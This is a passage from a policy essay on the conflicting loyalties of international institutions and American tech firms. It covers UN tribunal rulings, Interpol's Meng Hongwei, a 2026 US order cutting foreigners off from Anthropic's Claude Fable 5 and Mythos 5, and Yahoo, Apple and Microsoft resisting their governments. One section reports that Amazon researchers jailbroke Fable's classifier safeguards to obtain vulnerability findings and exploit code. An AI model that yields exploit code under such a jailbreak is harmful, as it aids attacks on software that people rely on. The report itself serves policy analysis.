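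The United States argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay the Tribunal's awards, and the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could. In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the Court decided by nine votes to three that it could not. The Tribunal was a real court rather than an advisory committee, because its judgments were "final and without appeal" and it could order the Secretary-General to reverse a decision. Its judgments bound the UN as an employer, and therefore bound the Assembly as part of the UN.

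The objecting governments replied that the Charter gives the Assembly control of the budget. The judges answered that the power to approve a budget does not include a right to default on existing debts. The governments also argued that a body cannot create a tribunal with power over itself, but national legislatures do this whenever they set up courts that can rule against them. The governments had a precedent in the League of Nations, which had rejected some of its own tribunal's awards in 1946. The judges set it aside because the League had been winding itself up under a different treaty.

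The ruling was narrow. The judges did not decide whether the dismissals were lawful, and they confirmed that the Assembly could abolish the Tribunal or provide for review of its future judgments. The Assembly paid the awards, but in 1955 it amended the Tribunal's statute to let member states seek review of judgments, even in cases to which they were not parties. An institution's own rules protect people only until the institution changes them, and a steward's charter has the same weakness if the people it restrains can amend it.

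A similar dispute arose at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency in Paris. Its American director-general, Luther Evans, refused to renew the contracts of Americans who would not appear before the loyalty board. They took their cases to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which also hears claims from other agencies' staff. In 1955 it ruled for Peter Duberg and several colleagues, holding that the head of an international organisation may not help carry out one member government's policy. The tribunal thus addressed the conflict of duties directly, faulting the employer for serving one member as well as for breaking a contract.

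### How the order fared in American courts

The order was still in force three decades after the crisis. David Ozonoff, a doctor, passed an FBI investigation in 1970 before writing a monograph for the World Health Organization (WHO). When he wanted to work there again, he objected to another check. In *David Ozonoff v. William P. Berzak*, Breyer (1984) wrote for a federal appeals court that the order violated the First Amendment as applied to WHO applicants. Under the order, "advocacy of revolution" counted against them, and that phrase could cover someone who argued for sweeping but peaceful change.

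The government argued that the board only gave advice, which the WHO could disregard. Breyer thought an official finding of doubtful loyalty would probably keep an applicant from getting the job anyway, and that people who wanted such jobs would be careful about what they said. His point also undermines the idea that the Secretary-General stayed independent because the Secretary-General formally made the decision.

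William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who wrote books about China, passed the loyalty check, which was meant to protect American interests, three years running and advised a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia. In 1983 his clearance stalled for about twenty months and he lost that year's contract, so he returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government.

In *Hinton v. Devine*, Troutman (1986) found that no part of the order was enforceable as written. The government had argued that all Americans who worked for international organisations were "de facto" representatives of the United States, which is what Article 100 of the Charter exists to prevent. Troutman did not need to rely on the Charter to reject this argument, because the order was too vague and the government's interest too weak to justify burdening free speech. He also barred the government from sending international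 organisations reports on citizens' loyalty, and the government abandoned its appeal.

American staff therefore got their strongest protection from their own constitution, 33 years after Truman signed the order. Colleagues from countries without independent courts would have had no similar remedy. Both judges left open whether a president could run a better-drafted programme.

### Two Chinese officials

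Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, headed the UN's economic and social affairs department from 2012 to 2017. In December 2018 he said on CCTV, China's state broadcaster, that a Chinese official at the UN could not yield at all on China's sovereignty and security. He gave the example of having UN guards remove Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist, from a 2017 forum on indigenous peoples. China called Isa a terrorist, which Isa denied.

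Wu was speaking to a home audience after he left office, and he may have exaggerated his part. But guards did remove Isa. By his own account, Wu used the UN's authority for his country's sake, which breaches Millett's rule of good faith to both principals. He did not claim that Beijing had instructed him. A ban on instructions does little to restrain an official who already agrees with his government, and it would do little to restrain a patriotic AI executive either.

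Meng Hongwei's case shows what happens when an official loses his government's favour. He became president of Interpol, the international police organisation, in 2016 while remaining a vice-minister of public security in China. Interpol's constitution requires members of its executive committee, which the president chairs, to represent the organisation and not their own countries. In September 2018 Meng flew from France to China and disappeared. On 7 October Chinese authorities announced they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. His wife called the case political persecution. He may well have taken bribes, but one of Interpol's more than 190 member countries had still removed its president without asking the others.

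### What treaty status protected

Treaty status protected the UN better than it protected its staff. The UN could bring claims against states, including an official's own state, and its employment disputes stayed out of national courts. The Red Cross in Geneva has comparable immunities. But UN officials' immunity covers what they do in their official capacity, and the American investigators were asking about private beliefs and associations. Staff remained citizens whom their governments could question or, as in Meng's case, imprison. States had promised in Article 100 not to influence staff, but they faced no direct penalty for breaking that promise.

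The UN's best practical defence may have been its multinational staff. Washington's loyalty checks reached only the Americans, so officials from dozens of other countries could carry on working. An American AI company has its headquarters, most of its senior officers and much of its technology within one government's reach. If Washington pressures those officers, the company has no comparable staff elsewhere to keep serving foreigners.

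## The June 2026 order to cut foreigners off from two Claude models

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff. Having foreign employees did not help Anthropic's users abroad. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

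### Eighteen days under the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people, so it gave that model only to vetted defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing.

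At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign national here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed but would comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for all customers.

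Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list was expected to cover more than 100 American companies and institutions, Nordqvist reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

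| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, while foreign partners waited |

The shutdown was less even than the table suggests, because some organisations had an older model, Mythos Preview, which Lutnick's letter did not cover. Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that two American firms, Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to it, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the new models while it was still testing them for danger.

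### How serious the flaw was

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Anthropic considered this routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and that all eight models the company tried could write the same exploit. If so, a hostile state gained nothing from this jailbreak that it couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own defence, and its results cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so someone more persistent might have obtained more.

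Rozenshtein summarised the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable before they turned to export controls. He said Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Another report, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic said officials had never raised this concern.

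Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reported that he credited such evaluations to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Both claims could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. But Commerce gave no public evidence for its view in June, so outsiders had to choose between the accounts of two interested parties.

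Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier, which took about two weeks. It says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. If Sacks is right that officials first asked for a fix, Anthropic could have paused Fable for everyone on its own authority, and its foreign users would have lost roughly as much as they did under the order. The pause would have been a safety decision for all its beneficiaries, and Washington would have had less reason to treat them differently by nationality.

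### Why a state might be right to stop a release

Anthropic itself believes that governments should be able to block unsafe AI releases, and foreigners have good reason to agree. A hospital in Nairobi may run the same software as one in Boston and have fewer engineers to repair it. If criminals could use Fable to hack hospitals, officials in Washington who stopped them would protect both. The Nairobi hospital might gladly give up a useful product for 18 days in return for that protection.

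A government could choose to control a model only if it lets an adversary do more than existing tools do. Anthropic's comparison with other models appeals to this standard. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argued that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that it is new may act too late. A cautious government may therefore restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if it suspects that other models have the same one. Hoefer acknowledged that nearly every advanced model would then qualify for restriction.

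This is a good argument for stopping Fable, but it applies to all users. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and most foreigners wanted Fable for ordinary work. Under the test for denial orders, it matters that Anthropic would not have turned these customers away without the order, as its statement made clear, and that the order did not require it to refuse Americans who posed the same risk.

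Officials may have had a practical reason for singling out foreigners. Congress had given them no general power to recall an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Export law was available and took effect immediately. If officials expected Anthropic to be unable to separate foreign users from the rest, they may have intended the ban as a recall for everyone. That would clear them of partiality in the original order, but not in how they relaxed it.

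### How a private letter became a worldwide ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations. It usually controls a product by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence immediately. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner worldwide. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments must sign off on licence applications but not on these letters.

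Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations concerns exports that would help military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He did not identify any such use of the Claude models, and his ban also covered people from other countries, such as Canada and Kenya. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same part of the Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

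Commerce relied on the deemed export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats showing controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco as an export to Canada. But it applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and Claude users receive neither. They get answers to their questions, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein thought export law fits the weights better than any other part of the model. A control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign engineers, possibly including people it needed to repair the flaw, but not ordinary users.

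Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why using a hosted model is probably not a release. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and had ruled that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model by "distillation", which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation hardly makes a chat with a model a release.

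Rozenshtein described a better theory for the government. Some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled "technology", for example if they contain information necessary to build tools for cyberattacks. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use of American technology. That suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

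In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a public rule on AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials would presume approval for 18 foreign partners, such as Japan and Belgium, and denial for everyone else, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A Kenyan company would have faced a presumption of denial, but it could have read the rule and objected. Lutnick's letter cut off Belgians and Kenyans alike, without notice.

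### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June an American customer, the San Jose legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government. The company relies on Canadian developers who work from Canada. It called the harm to its business "existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control statute. It also claimed protection under a law that stops presidents from using sanctions to block "informational materials", arguing that a model and its answers qualify.

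Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. By relenting quickly, the government avoided a ruling on whether using a hosted model is an export, so foreign users still don't know whether Commerce could lawfully cut them off again.

### Four ways Anthropic could have responded

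Suppose 1,000 hospitals depended on Fable, 100 of them American. Excluding only foreigners would have cut off 900 hospitals, but Anthropic shut Fable down for everyone, which would have cut off all 1,000. The shutdown treated the two groups alike only by making the American hospitals worse off, without helping the other 900. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many doubt there is anything good about it. If a thief takes one beneficiary's share of a trust, the trustee's duty of impartiality doesn't require him to destroy another's.

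Anthropic's stated reason for shutting down was that it could not tell who was foreign, so it was not acting out of impartiality either. Two weeks later, when it could supply a list of American organisations, it did so promptly and said it was pleased. A steward that could reliably check nationality might well have excluded only foreigners from the first night.

The shutdown may still have helped foreigners indirectly, because Americans who lose a product can complain to elected officials who need their votes. The four House members stressed the effect on users inside the United States. Legion is weaker evidence, since a ban on foreigners alone would also have stopped its Canadian developers. If a steward expects an order to end sooner when everyone loses access, it has a reason, independent of levelling down, to shut down for everyone. But it is then using its home customers as leverage,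 and it owes them an honest explanation.

Anthropic could have sued while complying in either way, and it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A judgment that hosted use is not an export would have protected foreign users against later letters as well as this one. But a lawsuit would have been slow and uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the models were back sooner than many courts decide on an injunction.

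Anthropic's tone changed during the talks. On 12 June it said that the order did not follow a fair or transparent process. Asked about Legion's lawsuit, it pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". Thanking the administration may have been the quickest way to get Fable back for people in Nairobi. But Anthropic may have been holding back, which Lord Justice Millett's rule forbids, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it was.

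Refusing outright would have exposed staff to prosecution under a statute that allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. It would probably have achieved little, because the government could have gone to court to enforce the order. It would also have been reckless if the government was right about the jailbreak.

### Who got Mythos back first

Under the letter of 26 June, a French engineer could use Mythos if she worked for an approved American bank, but not if she worked for ENISA in Athens. The criterion had changed from a person's citizenship to her employer's nationality. Many people depend on power grids and payment systems, which is a reasonable argument for restoring a defensive tool first to the organisations that run them, but the argument applies equally to power grids in Portugal. Anthropic had already vetted foreign partners for Project Glasswing. The government did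 not publish its reasons for choosing the organisations on its list.

Until 30 June Anthropic could attribute the difference to the law. After that date it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to foreigners, yet its foreign partners were still waiting while it continued to "coordinate with the government" about them. Anthropic could argue that it was protecting them, since Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and a steward that ignored his wishes might have lost access for everyone a second time. But this means the government still influenced who abroad could use Mythos after it had withdrawn the order.

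ENISA had to wait more than two months for Mythos 5. On 10 September a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency had the model and was testing it, The Next Web reported in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine. In August, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced wider access to the model's security capabilities through its cybersecurity partners. The Commission confirmed access only for ENISA, not for the many European banks and national authorities that had reason to want the model.

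The unequal treatment began before the order. The Next Web reported that in the spring, Mythos Preview found weaknesses in software that European banks and governments used every day, but that no European institution could see the findings for weeks. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. The Trump administration opposed wider civilian access at the time, so it is unclear how much the delay reflected Anthropic's own preferences.

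### What allies concluded

President Macron of France raised the matter on 17 June at the Group of Seven summit in Evian, where he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He wanted Europeans to get advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quoted an official of the United Arab Emirates who also wanted trusted partners to help set the standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Both men were asking for a place among the trusted partners, and neither proposal would have done much for a country that Washington does not trust.

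Others concluded that they should depend less on the United States. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that the order branded allies as adversaries and gave them a reason to act like adversaries. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that stands to gain from such a change, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". The EU and several European governments nevertheless joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, in the week before the controls ended. They evidently thought they could not yet do without American suppliers.

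### Early access for American agencies

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced a closer partnership with its home state. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to share jailbreaks quickly, give agencies its threat reports before publishing them, provide computing power, and set up teams to work on "shared government priorities".

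Testing before release can serve everyone, because flaws found in a model can be fixed before criminals in any country use them. But Mythos-class models find weaknesses in software used all over the world, so an agency that gets one a month early can repair American systems first. An intelligence agency can also use the weaknesses against foreigners before they know about them. An impartial steward would want the agencies to report what they find to the software's makers, and would offer comparable early access to competent testers abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but Anthropic made its new promises to the US government.

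These promises fit the executive order of 2 June, which Anthropic says it worked with officials to develop. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who also get it early. The US government therefore helps decide which foreign organisations get early access. The French government's AI council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, wrote in *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that this vision of state control closely mirrors China's. The comparison goes too far if developers can decline. But the framework is less voluntary than it looks, because Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

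### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the bureau brought into force a new rule on remote access to computing power, not the use of finished models such as Claude. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

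The rule is narrower than Lutnick's letter because it mostly targets companies from named countries rather than foreigners in general, but it brings the bureau closer to claiming that it can regulate services used from abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that the rule departs from the bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing, and doubted whether Congress had given the bureau this power, since the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. The bureau mainly avoids this problem by regulating the chips according to how their owners use them. That method would not easily extend to a user in Nairobi who sends questions to a server in the United States, so a second ban on foreign users of Claude would face the same legal doubts as the first.

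## Yahoo, Apple and Microsoft resisting their own government

Anthropic obeyed the June order and negotiated an end to it. Other American technology companies have fought their government in court. Admirers cite those fights as proof that a company can put its customers before its country, though a company may also refuse an order because obeying would be expensive or it wants foreign customers to see it refuse.

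Four questions help to separate these motives:

- What did refusing cost the company?
- Did it protect the company's compatriots, foreigners or both?
- Did the company use lawful means, such as an appeal, or did it disobey?
- What did it do once it had lost its last appeal?

A company would show impartiality most convincingly by refusing its government's demands on behalf of foreigners when refusing harms its own interests. Whether it eventually obeys also matters, because a company that always does can protect its customers only as far as its home state's courts allow. The same questions apply to newer disputes, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms for using Claude.

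### Yahoo's secret case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702. The act let two senior officials order communications companies to help with warrantless surveillance of people reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers, refused. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, and in April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply.

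Yahoo's lawyers gave their account of what followed in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014). They had to read the judgment without taking notes. When they finally got a copy, the government demanded a same-day answer. Yahoo appealed instead, and the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight. The court refused to suspend its order during the appeal, and Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt.

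Yahoo lost the appeal in August 2008. Selya (2008) held in *In re Directives* that the government needs no warrant for surveillance aimed at foreign powers or their agents abroad, and that its safeguards made these searches reasonable. He noted that Yahoo had presented no evidence of actual harm. But Yahoo's lawyers could hardly have found such evidence, because the government had filed a long classified appendix that they did not see until 2014.

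Yahoo had limited its arguments to the harm that "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, might suffer. It could argue almost nothing on behalf of foreigners abroad, whom the government most wanted to watch, because the Supreme Court had held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not protect a foreigner's property outside the country. Selya likewise weighed national security only against Americans' privacy.

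Yahoo did win one important point when both courts rejected the government's argument that the company could not rely on its customers' rights. Without that ruling, nobody could have challenged a secret order until prosecutors used the results in a criminal case. But Yahoo's defeat also did some harm, because officials, with the court's permission, showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

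Yahoo's case is hard to reconcile with the view that companies resist only for publicity. The government had told Yahoo's lawyers that they would have to wait 25 years to talk about it. Elizabeth Banker, who managed the case inside Yahoo, said the company fought because it was right and expected no publicity. She has an interest in saying so, but the secrecy supports her account, since customers cannot reward a refusal they have never heard of. Yahoo may still have had a commercial motive, such as fear of what customers would do if its cooperation ever leaked.

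### Apple in America, China and Britain

In December 2015 a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's iPhone but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a federal magistrate, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to give "reasonable technical assistance", including disabling a feature that could erase the phone's data after too many wrong passcodes, as DW's *Apple refuses court order* (2016) reported.

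Apple would have had to write a new version of the iPhone's operating system that lacked the erase feature and the lengthening delays between wrong guesses, and that accepted passcodes from a computer. The FBI could not write it alone, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The phone needs about 80 milliseconds to check a passcode, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or a million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

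Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) compared this software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. The government replied that Apple could restrict the software to this one phone and keep it on Apple's premises. This addressed much of the technical concern but not the legal one, because prosecutors elsewhere had many locked iPhones and could have asked for the same help. Other governments could have asked too, and Apple could no longer have told them that it had no such tool.

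The day before a hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because someone outside the FBI had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it withdrew the case. No court settled whether judges can use the All Writs Act of 1789, a general power to issue orders in support of a court's work, to force a company to defeat its own product's security. It is also unknown what Apple would have done after a final defeat.

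Apple presented its refusal as patriotic, citing "a love of our country" and tens of millions of American customers. The same lock also protects iPhones abroad, so the refusal helped foreigners as much as Americans.

Apple's Chinese customers fared worse. Chinese law required a local operator for iCloud, so since February 2018 a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government has stored the data of users in mainland China. Apple also moved the encryption keys to China. Until then, Chinese police had generally needed to go through the American legal system to get an account's contents. Apple said that it kept control of the keys and had built no back door. It could also argue that withdrawing iCloud would have left customers with less secure local services. But China then supplied about a fifth of Apple's revenue and assembled most of its iPhones, so refusing would have cost far more than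 the lawsuit in California. Apple also had no independent court to appeal to.

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, reportedly including those of users outside Britain. The order concerned an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, under which only the customer holds the encryption keys. In February Apple withdrew the setting from British customers instead of weakening it for everyone, and it challenged the order before a tribunal.

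The US government took Apple's side against Britain, nine years after demanding the company's help with the San Bernardino phone. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have exposed Americans' data. In October, newspapers reported a new British order that covered only users in Britain. A powerful home state can help a company resist other governments, but the US government had much less reason to object once Americans' data was safe.

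### Microsoft's Irish emails and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a New York magistrate issued a warrant for the emails of a suspected drug trafficker. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in America but refused to fetch the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that Congress had not extended the law on such warrants to data abroad. Microsoft agreed to let the trial judge hold it in contempt, without a penalty, so that it could appeal. It won the appeal in 2016, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

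Microsoft's position protected customers according to where their data was, not their nationality. The company stored email near the place where a customer claimed to live, and the suspect's citizenship was not in the court record. Most of the people who would have benefited were foreigners. But an American criminal could have put his emails beyond the reach of an ordinary warrant by claiming to live in Ireland, and the government reasonably objected to that.

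Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a company under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. Microsoft had publicly supported the bill, consistent with its argument for more than four years that Congress should write clearer rules, but the new rules gave the government the power Microsoft had argued it lacked.

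The Act does let a company ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is neither an American nor living in the United States, and if obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with Washington. Britain signed the first such agreement in 2019. A government with an agreement can send its own orders directly to American companies, but it may not target Americans. The statutory defence doesn't help a Kenyan customer unless Kenya signs an agreement, though courts can still consider a conflict with foreign law under older legal principles.

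A French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft on 10 June 2025 what it would do after losing its last appeal. Anton Carniaux, the company's legal director in France, said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, according to All About Industries. ActuIA quoted him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

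Eleven months later the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, was less direct. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), she told a committee of inquiry that a CLOUD Act demand for content requires a judge and probable cause, and that Microsoft contests every demand in court. She said Microsoft had never disclosed a French public body's data to foreign authorities and had had one case involving a private company in three years. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would have to obey if its appeals failed. She never got a yes-or-no answer and took this to mean yes. A Google representative told her plainly that his company obeys judges.

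De Bilbao's description of the CLOUD Act does not apply to Section 702, under which judges do not approve each foreign target individually. When the committee's chairman asked about such orders, the Google representative said American law let his company publish the number of requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

### The International Criminal Court's email

The Irish case was about disclosing data, but the International Criminal Court in The Hague had to worry about losing access to American services. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not serve a person on the sanctions list without a licence. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email.

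Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped serving the court, though Techzine noted that he spoke of "disconnecting" Khan's account. A Microsoft director then told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the account. Microsoft has since asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Even if the court made the decision, it may have given up one account to protect the rest. Either way, Microsoft did not openly refuse to apply the sanctions to Khan, the way it had once refused to fetch the emails from Dublin.

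The United States later added several of the court's judges to the list. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, cannot use Visa or Mastercard cards. The Google representative confirmed to the French committee that Guillou could not open a Gmail account even for private use. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court itself. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reported that the court has 180 days to address American "concerns" before American companies and banks must stop dealing with it.

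The court had prepared for this. By September it had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German alternative, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). But leaving Microsoft did not free the court from American law, because European suppliers may fear American sanctions too. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud provider, declined contracts with the court, and the Russian trade outlet CNews attributed such refusals to that fear in *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026).

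Other Europeans used to worry mainly that American agencies would read their data, as Lawfare observed, and now they also fear that Washington could switch off their services. The French committee's final report called France "vassalised" by its digital suppliers, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, and noted that the country's health data platform has begun to leave Microsoft. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft still have about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, so most customers will not leave soon.

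### Commercial interest as motive and safeguard

| Case | Cost of refusing | Who gained | Means | After the last appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Legal fees, threatened fines | Americans, if it had won | Secret litigation | Obeyed |
| Apple, US, 2016 | Legal fees, public anger | All iPhone owners | Open litigation | No final ruling |
| Apple, China, 2018 | Did not refuse | Nobody | None | Not tested |
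| Apple, Britain, 2025 | A security feature in one market | Customers outside Britain | Withdrawal and litigation | Not tested |
| Microsoft, Ireland, 2013–18 | Legal fees | Customers with data abroad | Open litigation | Accepted the new law |
| Microsoft, the prosecutor, 2025 | No open refusal | Nobody | None known | Not tested |

A sceptic can explain most of the cases in this table by the companies' interest in sales. Microsoft fought over the Dublin emails soon after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures had frightened its European customers. Apple was using privacy to sell its products when it refused the FBI, and it gave way in China when it might have lost a huge market by refusing. The companies that resisted could easily afford their legal bills. Only Yahoo's resistance is hard to explain this way, because it fought in secret and faced ruinous fines, but its legal argument was about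 the rights of Americans.

Foreign customers might reply that motives matter little to them. They cannot vote in the United States, but they can take their money elsewhere, which gives an American company a reason to defend them. De Bilbao relied on this when she told the committee that, given Microsoft's investments in Europe, cutting off its customers would be "suicidal". But as she also pointed out, Microsoft is not the American government, so it may still have to obey an order that would lose it a lot of money.

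The government sometimes takes such losses into account. When it imposed sanctions on the criminal court, it also issued licences for continuing business until April 2027, including one for email, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, called this a win for American technology companies and a sign that Washington did not want to strengthen Europe's case for its own suppliers. If he is right, the government softened the order because of the companies' interest in foreign sales, before anyone went to court. But the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Claude even though Anthropic also had foreign sales to lose.

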